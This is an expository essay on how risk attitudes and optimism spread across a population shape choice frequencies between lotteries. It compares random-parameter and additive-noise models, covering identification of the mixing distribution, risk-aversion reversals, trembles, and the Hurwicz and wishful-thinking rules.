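# Populations with varying risk attitudes: what choice data reveal about the mixture

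## Lotteries, risk attitudes and choice frequencies

A hundred people offered the same choice between a gamble and a sum of money rarely all choose the same way, although theories of choice under risk usually describe one person with one settled attitude to risk. One explanation is that people differ in how averse they are to risk, or in how optimistic they are about the gamble, and each chooses accordingly. The share of the group that takes the gamble then depends on how those attitudes are spread across it, which economists call the mixing distribution. Calculating the share from the mixing distribution takes a little algebra, but inferring the mixing distribution from observed shares is harder and sometimes impossible.

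In the Nobel lecture *Economic Choices*, McFadden (2000) recalled that applied work before the 1960s treated a market as a scaled-up representative consumer. When observations departed from what that consumer would do, researchers attributed the difference to errors in the data. Theory restricted average behaviour but did not explain the variation around it.

### Expected utility and its one-parameter families

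A lottery, or gamble, is a list of money prizes with their probabilities. A sure payment is a lottery with a single prize. A menu is the set of options available in one choice. Suppose lottery G pays $100 or $25 with equal probability. Its average payoff is $62.50, yet many people would prefer a sure $50.

Expected utility theory accounts for this by supposing that a person values money through a utility function u, which rises with the amount x but need not rise in a straight line. The value of a lottery with prizes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is the average of the utilities:

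U = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The person picks the lottery with the highest U. Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change any choice, so what matters is the curvature of u. If u flattens as x grows, the step from $25 to $50 raises u more than the step from $75 to $100, and the person is risk averse.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount of money that a person finds exactly as good as the lottery. It expresses risk aversion in money, since a more risk-averse person has a lower certainty equivalent for every risky lottery.

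Applied work mostly restricts u to a family in which a single number, the risk-aversion parameter ω, sets the curvature. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014), in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion*, describe two such families as by far the most widely used. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) has

u(x) = x^(1−ω) / (1−ω) for ω ≠ 1, and u(x) = log x for ω = 1

and constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has

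u(x) = (1 − e^(−ωx)) / ω for ω ≠ 0, and u(x) = x for ω = 0.

In both families, a higher ω means more risk aversion, and ω = 0 means the person cares only about the average payoff.

For a CRRA person with ω = 2, utility is u(x) = −1/x, so the expected utility of lottery G is ½(−1/100) + ½(−1/25) = −0.025. A sure amount c gives the same utility when −1/c = −0.025, so the certainty equivalent is $40. It is $50 for ω = 1 and $56.25 for ω = 0.5. A CARA person with ω = 0.02 per dollar has a certainty equivalent of about $49.59, so on this one lottery that person is hard to tell from a CRRA person with ω = 1.

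The two families predict different behavior when the stakes change. After adding $1,000 to both prizes of G, the CARA person still gives up $12.91 of average payoff to avoid the risk, but the amount the CRRA person with ω = 1 gives up falls from $12.50 to 66 cents. After multiplying both prizes by ten instead, only the CRRA certainty equivalent also rises exactly tenfold. An estimate of "risk aversion" therefore means little unless the reader knows which family it belongs to.

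Either family is convenient because it describes a person's attitude to risk with one number and a population with a distribution of that number. This is a strong simplification. Experiments have found systematic departures from expected utility, and people seem to differ in how far they depart from it as well as in how risk averse they are.

### Choice frequencies and their two readings

A stochastic choice rule specifies the probability or population share with which each option is chosen from every menu, including menus that researchers have not yet tested. If 40% of choices from the menu {G, $50} go to G, the rule assigns 0.40 to G in that menu.

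The 40% can describe a population or an individual. In the population reading, people have different but stable preferences, and 40% of them prefer G. In the individual reading, one person faces the menu many times and chooses G 40% of the time, perhaps because their mood or attention shifts, or because they make mistakes. Lin (2026) points out in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* that the same mathematics applies to both, since a distribution over preferences generates the choices whether it describes how many people hold each preference or how often one person holds it.

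Real choice data probably reflect both differences between people and variation within each person. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, list these as separate sources of randomness. They cite experiments going back to 1969 in which individuals often chose differently in apparently identical situations, even when little time passed between choices.

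If each person chooses only once, the frequencies cannot separate these sources, but repeated choices can help. Suppose everyone chooses between G and $50 twice, and 40% take G the first time. If preferences are stable, the same 40% take G the second time and nobody switches. If instead each person takes G with probability 0.4, independently on each occasion, 48% switch.

### Noise on the options or variation in the preference

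There are two standard ways to build a stochastic choice rule, and they put the randomness in different places.

An additive-noise model starts from one utility function that everybody shares. It then adds to the utility of each option an independent random error, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution the model is called probit. If they follow a particular skewed distribution (the type I extreme value distribution) it is called logit, and the probability of choosing a lottery g over a lottery h has a simple form:

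P(g over h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[U(g) − U(h)]))

The parameter λ measures how closely choices follow utility. When λ is near zero, the person chooses each of the two options with probability near one half, and as λ grows, the person almost always chooses the one with higher utility. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used normally distributed errors in the 1920s, and R. Duncan Luce derived the logit formula from an axiom about choice probabilities in 1959. McFadden drew on their work to make logit a practical tool for economists.

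In a random-preference model, a preference is drawn from a distribution and the person chooses the best option under that preference, with no errors on the options themselves. When the preferences differ only in one or a few numbers, such as ω, it is a random-parameter model. Lin traces the random-preference approach to Block and Marschak's (1959) discussion paper, *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, which appeared in a volume the following year.

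The random-parameter model and the additive-noise model can both produce the 40% share of choices for G. In a random-parameter model with CRRA utility, the certainty equivalent of G is above $50 for everyone with ω below 1 and below $50 for everyone with ω above 1, so 40% of choices go to G if 40% of people have ω below 1. In the additive-noise model, everyone could have ω = 2. G then has a utility of −0.025 and the sure $50 has a utility of −0.020, so without noise everyone would choose the money. With λ at about 81, the logit formula still predicts that they choose G 40% of the time.

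The same two populations choose differently between a sure $50 and a sure $49. In the random-parameter population, nobody takes the $49, because every utility function rises with money. In the additive-noise population, about 49% do, because the two utilities are so close that errors large enough to explain the choices about G are much larger than the gap between them. Few people would defend that prediction. A defender of additive noise could reasonably reply that errors should shrink when the comparison is easy, but the standard model does not include this effect.

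Echenique and Tserenjigmid raise a more basic objection. Under expected utility, a lottery that is a fifty-fifty mixture of two others must have a utility exactly halfway between theirs. Independent errors on all three lotteries break that relation with probability one, so the noisy utilities on which people act don't have the expected utility form even if the shared utility function does.

Apesteguia and Ballester reserve "random utility model" for additive noise and contrast it with "random preference model". For Lin, and for many theorists, "random utility" means a distribution over preferences, which is close to the opposite usage. The two are easy to confuse because, with a finite set of options, any randomly drawn utility can be written as a fixed part plus an error, provided the errors on different options may be correlated. If ω varies across people, for instance, a person with a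 low ω has "errors" that favour all the riskier lotteries together. The additive-noise model is therefore distinctive because its errors are independent across options, not because they are added to utility.

### What unlimited data could reveal

A researcher who wants to learn the mixing distribution in a random-parameter model can face two obstacles. One is sampling error, which shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. If 40% of the population would choose G, a sample of 100 people will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point.

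The other obstacle is a failure of identification, which more data of the same kind do not fix. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) asks, roughly, whether we would know the parameter if we knew the population from which the data come. Two populations are observationally equivalent if they produce the same choice frequencies in every menu observed. A mixing distribution is identified when no other distribution that the model allows is observationally equivalent to it. Lewbel stresses that identification comes logically before estimation. If a parameter is not identified, no estimator can be relied on to converge to its true value as the sample grows.

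Suppose the whole population chooses from {G, $50}, so that there is no sampling error, and exactly 40% take G. Under CRRA utility, this means that 40% of people have ω below 1 and 60% have ω above 1, but it doesn't show how far below or above. Half of that 60% could have ω = 1.1 and the other half ω = 10, or all of them could have ω = 1.5. Even assuming that ω is normally distributed doesn't determine its distribution, because any standard deviation σ fits as long as the mean is 1 + 0.253σ.

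Demand for insurance depends on the whole distribution of risk attitudes, not only on the average. If each person owns $100 and has an even chance of losing $75, a much likelier loss than insurers normally cover, going without insurance is the lottery G. Full cover at a premium of $50 leaves a sure $50. So 60% of people buy it. The insurer now considers a new contract with the same cover at $60, which leaves a sure $40. Since $40 is the certainty equivalent of G at ω = 2, only people with ω above 2 will want it. The table gives demand in four populations. The last is the additive-noise population, in which everyone has ω = 2.

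| Population | Average ω | Buy at $50 | Buy at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% have ω = 0.5, 60% have ω = 1.75 | 1.25 | 60% | 0% |
| ω spread evenly between 0 and 2.5 | 1.25 | 60% | 20% |
| 40% have ω = 0.05, 60% have ω = 2.05 | 1.25 | 60% | 60% |
| All have ω = 2, with logit noise | 2 | 60% | 50% |

The first three populations have the same average and the same observed demand, but their demand for the new contract ranges from zero to 60%. The expected payout is $37.50 per policy, so the old premium earns the insurer $7.50 per person in the population. The new premium would earn nothing in the first population, $4.50 per person in the second and $13.50 in the third. Whether the insurer should raise the price therefore depends on a feature of the distribution that it can't infer from the average or from existing sales.

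The first serious test of McFadden's methods was also to forecast demand for something new, the BART rail system then under construction around San Francisco. In an essay for Access Magazine, McFadden described starting from the idea of a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, at which people switch from one option to another. The official forecast in 1973 was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a model of their choices and forecast 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

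McFadden added that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons. The model had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep using buses once the trains ran. A model can match an observed share while being wrong about the preferences that produced it, just as all four rows of the table match the 60%.

The obvious remedy is to observe more menus. In one of Lewbel's examples, a yes-or-no outcome depends on whether the sum of an observed number and a hidden one is greater than zero, and the observed number varies independently of the hidden one. As the observed number varies, the share of yes answers traces out the distribution of the hidden number. For the lottery G, the hidden number is a person's certainty equivalent, and the observed number is the negative of the sure amount on offer. A researcher who randomly assigns different sure amounts to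 people learns what share of the population has a certainty equivalent above each amount, and can convert these shares into a distribution of ω.

The range of amounts offered limits what the method can reveal. Sure payments between $40 and $56.25 reveal the distribution of ω between 0.5 and 2. Outside that range, they reveal only the share of people in each tail, not how ω is distributed within it. An assumption about the shape of the distribution can fill the gap. If 60% buy at $50 and 20% buy at $60, exactly one normal distribution fits, with a mean of about 1.23 and a standard deviation of about 0.91. But the uniform distribution from 0 to 2.5 fits those two shares equally well, so the estimate depends on assuming normality.

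Lin notes that when a model places no restriction on preferences, different distributions of preferences can generate identical choice frequencies in every menu, so even data from all menus may not be enough to recover the mixing distribution. Whether it can be recovered then depends on which preferences the model allows.

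## The choice rule when risk aversion varies across people

When people differ only in ω, a single number usually captures everything about a pair of options that matters for their shares. Suppose everyone with ω below some value prefers one option and everyone above it prefers the other. That value is the cut-off, written ω*, and the two options form an ordered pair. The people who choose the riskier option are then exactly the people below the cut-off. If F(ω) is the share of the population whose risk aversion is below ω, the choice rule is

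share choosing the riskier option = F(ω*)

The share depends on the prizes and probabilities only through the cut-off ω*, and on the population only through the distribution F. People exactly at the cut-off are indifferent, but they don't affect the share if ω is continuously distributed.

A gamble and a sure sum always form an ordered pair, because the gamble's certainty equivalent falls steadily as ω rises, so it can cross the sure sum only once. Two gambles form an ordered pair if the chance of ending up with less than $c is higher for the first gamble at low values of c and higher for the second at high values, with a single switch in between. Other pairs can have several cut-off values of ω. For example, if only people with ω between 1 and 3 prefer an option, its share is F(3) − F(1). This share is no harder to calculate, but greater risk aversion no longer always favours the same option.

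### A long shot against five dollars

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, use a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise, against a sure $5. Under CRRA utility a person is indifferent when

0.9 + 0.1 × 60^(1−ω) = 5^(1−ω)

which happens at ω of about 0.185 (they round it to 0.19). The long shot pays $6.90 on average, so a risk-neutral person takes it, but a little risk aversion is enough to tip the choice. Someone with ω = 0.5 values it at only $2.80.

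Now let ω follow a logistic distribution, which has much the same shape as a normal one, around a central value m. The share choosing the long shot is then

F(ω*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ[ω* − m]))

This has the same form as the logit formula, with the cut-off and the centre of the population in place of the two utilities. Here, though, λ multiplies a difference in risk aversion rather than in utility, and it measures how alike people are rather than how accurately they choose.

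The table compares the two rules. In the middle column, ω varies around the value in the left column, with λ = 4, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.45. In the right column, everyone has that same left-column ω and chooses by the logit formula with λ = 1.

| ω | Long shot's share, ω varies | Long shot's share, logit noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 25% |
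| 0.75 | 9% | 22% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 44% |

At ω = 0.25 and ω = 0.5 the two rules give similar shares. The logit share stops falling at about ω = 0.75 and then climbs back towards one half. A person with ω = 5 values the long shot at $1.03, but under the logit rule chooses it over $5 on 44% of occasions. With CARA utility the cut-off is about 0.02, and the logit share starts to rise at about 0.11.

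As Apesteguia and Ballester point out, this makes risk aversion hard to estimate. A share of 24.5% fits both ω = 0.5 and ω = 1.15. If someone always takes the $5, fitting this rule to their choices gives an estimate of ω = 0.75, however risk averse they are, because that value makes the $5 most likely. Raising λ brings the lowest possible share closer to zero but doesn't change the ω at which it occurs.

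### A third option

If the menu also includes a coin toss that pays $2 or $10, people with ω below about 0.10 take the long shot, people with ω above about 0.65 take the sure $5, and everyone in between takes the coin toss. In the logistic population centred on 0.5, 17% take the long shot, 48% take the coin toss and 35% take the $5.

If the coin toss is removed, the 48% of people who chose it split at a risk aversion of 0.185. Those between 0.10 and 0.185 move to the long shot, which gains about 5 percentage points, and those between 0.185 and 0.65 move to the $5, which gains nearly 43. If the $5 is removed instead, everyone who chose it moves to the coin toss, because anyone cautious enough to want the $5 also prefers the coin toss to the long shot.

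Logit cannot reproduce this. It makes each option's share proportional to e^(λU), so the ratio between two shares does not depend on the other options in the menu. Removing an option therefore raises all the remaining shares by the same factor.

| Menu | Long shot | Coin toss | Sure $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three options | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| No coin toss, ω varies | 22% | – | 78% |
| No coin toss, logit | 32% | – | 68% |
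| No sure $5, ω varies | 17% | 83% | – |
| No sure $5, logit | 26% | 74% | – |

The shares in the full menu give two points on the mixing distribution, F(0.10) = 17% and F(0.65) = 65%. When the coin toss is removed, the long shot's share is F(0.185), which the data only show to be between 17% and 65%. The more precise figure for the varying population depends on assuming a logistic shape. The prediction for removing the $5 doesn't need this assumption, since it uses only the order of the options.

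### The population and its average member

In the logistic population, the average person, with ω = 0.5, takes the coin toss from the full menu, as do slightly less than half of the others. The average can be an even worse guide in other populations. If half the people have ω = 0 and half have ω = 1, the average is again 0.5, so the representative consumer of older applied work would take the coin toss. Nobody in this population does, because the risk-neutral half take the long shot and the other half take the $5.

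A population that is more risk averse on average may take more risk. If half the people have ω = 0 and half have ω = 2, the average is 1, and half of them choose the long shot over $5. In a population where everyone has ω = 0.5, nobody does. The riskier option's share is lower in every ordered pair only if the more risk-averse population has no larger share of people below any value of ω, which a higher mean does not guarantee.

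The average person's choice also predicts poorly how a group responds when the terms change. Raising the sure sum from $5 to $5.50 lowers the cut-off from 0.185 to about 0.13. The average member of the logistic population already took the cash and still does, but the 3.4% of people with ω between the old and new cut-offs switch to the cash, so the long shot's share falls from 22.1% to 18.7%. In the population split between 0 and 1, nobody has ω between the two cut-offs, so the share stays at one half.

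### Why additive noise turns the share around

Apesteguia and Ballester call a model monotone if, in every ordered pair, the probability of choosing the riskier option falls as ω rises. They show that random-parameter models are always monotone. If the whole distribution of ω shifts upwards while the lotteries stay the same, the cut-off doesn't move, so the share of people below it, who choose the riskier option, can only fall. This argument doesn't require a logistic distribution or expected utility, so it also works for patience or any other taste that orders the options.

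For additive noise they prove nearly the opposite. With CRRA or CARA utility and independent errors from any common distribution, every ordered pair with a cut-off has a level of risk aversion beyond which the probability of choosing the riskier option rises again. The gap between the utility of the long shot and the utility of $5 is positive when ω is below the cut-off, zero at the cut-off and negative above it. But as ω becomes very large, both utilities shrink towards zero, so the gap does too. It must therefore turn back towards zero at some point, and from there the errors have more and more influence on the choice. This defect affects probit as well as logit.

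Larger stakes make the problem worse by lowering the turning point. Multiplying every prize by k multiplies a CRRA utility gap by k^(1−ω), which leaves the cut-off unchanged but enlarges the gap less for more risk-averse people. For the long shot, the turning point falls from 0.75 to about 0.42 when all prizes are ten times as large, and to about 0.34 when they are a hundred times as large. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that it eventually reaches the cut-off. At high stakes, then, almost nobody who prefers the safe option can receive an estimate much above 0.185 from this pair.

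Part of the trouble comes from units. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014) assume that CRRA prizes are at least 1, and this assumption matters. Measuring the same prizes in tens of dollars, with λ still at 1, makes the logit share of the long shot fall steadily with ω, to 0.1% at ω = 2, although neither the people nor the lotteries have changed. The new units multiply the utility gap by a factor that grows with ω, which happens to cancel the gap's shrinkage, but only for small prizes. In the rescaled model, a gamble on $10 or $600 against a sure $50 gives the same choice shares as the original gamble did in dollars.

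One might hope that a better-chosen utility function would avoid this. The 2014 paper has a general argument against that hope, at least when everyone has the same noise. Let Anne be more risk averse than Bob, and offer both a gamble g or a sure sum c. Anne chooses g less often than Bob only if

U_A(g) − u_A(c) < U_B(g) − u_B(c)

Rearranged, this means that the average of u_A − u_B over the prizes of g is smaller than its value at c. For that to hold at every c, it must hold when c equals each of the prizes, but an average can't be smaller than every one of the numbers being averaged. So there is always some sure sum at which Anne takes the gamble more often. A critic might give some of these cases little weight, because the sum may be so low that both people clearly prefer the gamble. The failures for CRRA and CARA are more serious, since they occur where the more cautious person clearly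 prefers the safe option.

Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, proposed a model called contextual utility, which deals with the units directly by dividing the utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. For the long shot against $5, the rescaled gap is 0.03 at ω = 0, −0.08 at 0.5, −0.29 at 1 and −0.71 at 2, and it keeps falling as ω rises. In one data set, Wilcox found that contextual utility explained choices at least as well as other models and did especially well at prediction.

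The repair works when the two lotteries involve only three different prizes, as they do here, but it can fail when there are more. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, give a counterexample in which one lottery pays 2, 3, 8 or 10 with equal probability and the other pays 4 or 7. With CRRA utility, the rescaled advantage of the second lottery rises to about 0.27 when ω is between 5 and 6, then falls back towards 0.25. This reversal is much smaller than the one in the logit column above.

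### Noise that differs between people and menus

So far we have assumed that the noise is the same for everyone. A defender of additive noise could reply that more risk-averse people may also choose with less noise, and that if each person has their own noise level, the scale of their utility function no longer matters much. Researchers often estimate risk aversion and noise levels together. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) tests the limits of this defence.

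Their definition of a safer option is narrower than the one based on the cut-off. One lottery is safer than another if both have the same average payoff but the second has more spread-out payoffs, so that every risk-averse person prefers the first. A reversal occurs when the more risk-averse of two people chooses the safer lottery less often. In their example, Anne (ω = 0.8) is more risk-averse than Bob (ω = 0.3). Both have CRRA utility and choose with normally distributed noise, but Anne's choices are more precise because her noise has half the variance of Bob's. The table gives the probability that each takes the sure sum, at the original stakes and with all payoffs tripled.

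| Sure sum or even gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled | Bob, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or $4 and $12 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| $10, or $4 and $16 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| $14, or $6 and $22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Anne plays safe more often than Bob in every row at the original stakes and less often in every row at the tripled stakes. Tripling the payoffs multiplies her utility gap by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or about 2.16. Anne's lower noise makes her play safe more often at the original stakes, but the noise stays fixed as the stakes rise, so Bob's faster-growing utility gap eventually outweighs it. In the first row, this happens once the stakes have roughly doubled. A researcher who saw only the tripled choices could fit the same model perfectly and conclude that Bob is less risk averse than Anne, even though he plays safe more often.

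Perhaps the noise should also depend on the menu, since people may concentrate harder when more money is at stake. Sung and Wincelberg therefore allow the probability of choosing S over R to be

F((U(S) − U(R)) / σ(S, R))

where F here is the distribution of the noise, not of risk aversion. Each person has their own F and their own σ, and σ can vary from menu to menu. They require only that σ be continuous, so that nearly identical menus have nearly identical noise. Their main theorem is that, if Anne is more risk averse than Bob, reversals occur under every such specification exactly when the curvature ratio

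u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

is unbounded, meaning that it exceeds any number one cares to name at some amount of money x.

A small even-odds risk of gaining or losing d around an amount x lowers a person's expected utility by about ½|u″(x)|d², so the ratio compares Bob's utility loss from the same small risk with Anne's. For the CRRA utilities in the example, the ratio is 0.375 × √x, which grows without limit as x grows. However large Anne's advantage in precision is, Bob's loss relative to hers outweighs it for large enough x. With CARA utility, the ratio grows exponentially.

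Menu-dependent noise might still prevent a reversal if Anne's noise shrank fast enough at high stakes. The proof rules this out by diluting the high-stakes choice. It replaces S and R with options that pay them out with only a tiny probability λ and otherwise pay the same ordinary lottery. Both people's utility gaps shrink by the factor λ, so the ratio between the gaps is unchanged. But both options are now almost identical to the ordinary lottery, so by continuity each person's noise is close to its level for that lottery. The noise can therefore no longer vary much with the stakes, and a large enough ratio produces a reversal.

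The reversal guaranteed by that argument might be very small. In the diluted menu both people choose nearly at random, so Anne may take the safer option with probability 0.5001 and Bob with 0.5002. The theorem rules out a model with no reversals, but a model's reversals could still be too small to notice. The table's gaps of 3 to 9 percentage points at stakes below $70 are better evidence that the problem matters in practice.

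The theorem still applies when the noise is in certainty equivalents, because its conclusion holds under any smooth, increasing transformation of expected utility. A discontinuous error can avoid that conclusion. For example, if each person chooses their preferred option with a fixed probability, and Anne's probability is higher, she always chooses the safe option more often.

Another way out is to change the utility function. If the curvature ratio is bounded, some noise specification avoids every reversal, and ordinary probit with a suitable noise level for each person is enough. Sung and Wincelberg name three families with this property:

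- Equicautious HARA utilities, for which absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′) is 1/(α + βx), with the same β for everybody. When β = 1 this is u(x) = log(α + x), and people differ only in α.
- Sum-ex utilities, which are weighted averages of two fixed CARA utilities. People differ in the weight on the more risk-averse one.
- Sum-power utilities, which do the same with two fixed CRRA utilities.

The mixtures avoid reversals because their curvatures are mixtures too. If Anne puts weight a on the more risk-averse utility and Bob puts a smaller weight b on it, the ratio of Bob's curvature to Anne's always lies between b/a and (1 − b)/(1 − a). However, the researcher has to fix the two extreme levels of risk aversion in advance. Simply adding parameters does not prevent reversals. Expo-power utility, a popular generalisation of CARA, still implies them, as do HARA utilities when β differs between people.

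A reversal is not a defect in the model if cautious people do become the boldest at higher stakes, and a model that ruled it out would then be wrong. Sung and Wincelberg cite experiments by Bruner (2017) in which more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two lotteries with the same average payoff. This is evidence against systematic reversals, but hardly against occasional ones.

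### When both options are risky

Keffert and Schweizer accept most of the case against adding noise to expected utility, but think the critics ask for monotonicity where nobody should expect it. In their example, lottery X pays 4, 9 or 12 with equal probability, and lottery Y pays 4 with probability 1/3 and 10 with probability 2/3. Both contain the same one-in-three chance of 4, so the choice depends on whether a person prefers 10 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 12. Under CRRA utility the cut-off is ω = 4.91, and everyone above it prefers Y.

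Extremely risk-averse people prefer Y only slightly, because they care about almost nothing except the worst outcome, which is 4 in both lotteries. Keffert and Schweizer measure strength of preference by the compensating premium, the amount one would have to add to every prize of the less attractive lottery to make the two equally good. The premium in favour of Y is largest at ω = 6 and declines towards zero as ω rises further. If people make more mistakes when they care less about the difference, the most risk-averse should choose Y less reliably than people with ω = 6, so it is not a flaw in a model to predict this.

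The random-parameter model does not account for strength of preference. Everyone above the cut-off chooses Y with certainty, however far above it they are, and even if they would give up almost nothing to get Y. Keffert and Schweizer give an example with a similar pair of lotteries, in which everyone with ω above 1.20 prefers the safer one. If the safer lottery's worst prize falls by 0.01 units of money, people with ω above 10.16 switch to the other lottery. The model would therefore predict that nearly everyone in an extremely risk-averse population switches.

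Their alternative requires monotonicity only when the compensating premium rises with ω. The premium always rises with ω when one option is a sure sum. Under CRRA or CARA utility, it also rises when both lotteries have two prizes with matching probabilities and one lottery's prizes are further apart. Most menus used in experiments are of one of these kinds. Random-parameter models meet this weaker requirement, and so does a new model in which the noise applies to the premiums. A model with noise on certainty equivalents meets it under CARA, where the premium is the difference between the two certainty equivalents, but not under CRRA. For example, if people with CRRA utility and ω above 1.67 chose between 4,500 or 50 at even odds and 2,500 or 1,000 at even odds, they would become less likely to choose the safer lottery as their risk aversion rose.

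The objection holds for pairs like X and Y, but it has little force for the choice between the long shot and $5, where one option is a sure sum and the premium rises with ω throughout, yet the logit share still reverses direction. How much the failure distorts estimates is a separate question. Using Danish lottery choices, Keffert and Schweizer found that the standard model's estimates largely agreed with the others once each person had their own noise level. This is compatible with the theorem about reversals, which matter most when a researcher uses such estimates to predict choices at different stakes.

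In random-parameter models, a more risk-averse person can also bear more risk when choosing among three options. Sung and Wincelberg construct an example with two people whose ω fluctuates. The less risk-averse person always takes a middle option. With CARA utility, the more risk-averse person usually does too, but takes the steadiest option about 4% of the time and the most variable one equally often. An even split between those two is riskier overall than the middle option, so the more risk-averse person bears more risk. The steadiest option carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad outcome and the middle option half that chance, which leads the more risk-averse person to choose the most variable option when ω is at the top of its range. The example is contrived, but it shows that monotonicity in pairs does not carry over to larger menus.

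### Dominated options and the tremble

The cut-off rule gives no share to a dominated option, one that everybody in the model ranks below another on the menu, such as the sure $49 beside the sure $50. This is a problem in ordinary data, where someone may take the $49, perhaps by ticking the wrong box, even though that choice has zero probability under the model.

In the menus that Anne and Bob faced, one lottery spreads out another without changing its average, so everyone with ω above 0 prefers the original and everyone with ω below 0 prefers the spread. The cut-off is therefore exactly 0, whatever the stakes, and the model predicts that the riskier option will have the same share, F(0), in all three rows of their table and in all three tripled versions. If nobody enjoys risk, that share is zero and the model cannot produce any difference between Anne and Bob. Sung and Wincelberg leave random-parameter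 models out of their main analysis for this reason. The models avoid reversals in these menus only because they do not allow the choices to vary.

In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) had participants face the same decision problems twice. Participants chose dominated options a few times, less often than the additive-noise model predicted but more often than the random-preference model could explain.

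The usual repair is a tremble, a small fixed probability κ that a person chooses against their own preference. The riskier option's share becomes

(1 − κ)F(ω*) + κ(1 − F(ω*)) = κ + (1 − 2κ)F(ω*)

With κ = 0.03, the sure $49 gets 3% of choices, and the long shot's share in the logistic population centred on 0.5 rises from 22.1% to 23.8%. Since 1 − 2κ is positive, the share still falls whenever F(ω*) falls, so the tremble preserves monotonicity. *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared combinations of random preferences, additive noise and trembles on two samples of 46 people who each made 90 choices. Random preferences with a tremble fitted best, although this was in combination with rank-dependent theory, which generalises expected utility by letting people weight probabilities unevenly.

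A tremble makes the tails of the mixing distribution harder to read. If 3% of people choose the long shot over $5, they may be the 3% with ω below 0.185, or the whole population may lie above 0.185 and slip 3% of the time. A menu with a dominated option can separate the two explanations, because people choose the dominated option only when they tremble. If 3% take $49 over $50, then κ = 0.03, and the researcher can recover F(ω*) from any other share P as (P − κ)/(1 − 2κ). This assumes κ is the same in both menus. People probably slip less often when comparing $49 with $50 than when comparing two gambles. If so, the correction is too small, and some of the apparent risk takers are people who made a mistake.

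## The choice rule when optimism varies across people

Two people who value money in exactly the same way may still disagree about a gamble, because one gives more weight to its best outcomes. The optimism parameter α, a number between 0 and 1, measures this weight. It enters the choice rule much as ω did, except that a higher α makes a gamble more attractive. If everyone above a cut-off α* takes the riskier option, and F(α) is now the share of people whose optimism is below α, then

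share choosing the riskier option = 1 − F(α*)

### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a simple rule of this kind in 1951. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he had in mind situations where the evidence is too sparse to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. A person then values an option at

α × (utility of its best outcome) + (1 − α) × (utility of its worst outcome)

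Suppose a bet pays M at best and m at worst, and the alternative is a sure sum c between the two. A person is indifferent when α equals

q = [u(c) − u(m)] / [u(M) − u(m)]

The number q is the utility of the sure sum, measured as a fraction of the distance from m to M, and under Hurwicz's rule it is the cut-off for α. If utility is linear in money, q is 1/3 when the earlier lottery G, which pays $100 or $25, is offered against a sure $50. Sure sums of $40 and $60 give cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.47, so choices at different sure sums reveal the distribution of α.

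This depends on knowing the utility function. With log utility (CRRA with ω = 1), the cut-off for $50 is 1/2, and with ω = 2, it is 2/3. Someone with α = 0.4 takes the bet if their utility is linear but refuses it if their utility is logarithmic.

The rule ignores probabilities, which is an obvious weakness for lotteries, where people know them. With linear utility, the long shot that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise has a cut-off of about 0.07 against $5, and the cut-off would be the same if the chance of $60 were 0.9.

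The rule also ignores everything between the best and worst outcomes. A follow-up post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), compares two options that differ only in their middle outcome. The option with the better middle outcome is never worse and sometimes better, but Hurwicz's rule ranks the two equally. Everyone in the population is therefore indifferent, whatever their α, so the mixing distribution doesn't determine how many people choose each option.

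*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) gave axioms for Hurwicz's rule, and the post adapts them to allow a separate weight for each rank, from the worst outcome to the best. We can infer a person's weights from the sure amounts they find as good as uncertain options. Suppose there are three possible states of the world, and utility runs from 0 to 1. If someone finds a sure 0.5 as good as an option that yields 1 in one state and 0 in the other two, their weight on the best outcome is 0.5. If they find a sure 0.8 as good as an option that yields 1 in two states and 0 in the third, their top two weights add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.3 for the middle outcome and 0.2 for the worst. However, the mixing distribution must then describe several weights per person instead of one.

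### Wishful thinking

Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, derive a rule that uses probabilities but still has only one parameter. In their model, a person starts from accurate probabilities and can distort them, but cannot treat any outcome as more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as it really is. For each option, the person adopts the beliefs within this limit that make the option look best.

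Doing this means raising the probability of the best outcome to the limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. The remaining outcomes get probability zero. With α = 0.5 a probability can at most double, so the best half of the outcomes gets all the probability. In general, an option is worth the average utility of its best 1 − α share of outcomes, an average that statisticians call the superquantile. At α = 0 this is ordinary expected utility, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the utility of the best outcome. So α = 0 means realism here but extreme pessimism in Hurwicz's rule.

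The beliefs can contradict one another. A person with α = 0.5 is certain that the coin will land heads when considering a bet on heads, and certain that it will land tails when considering a bet on tails.

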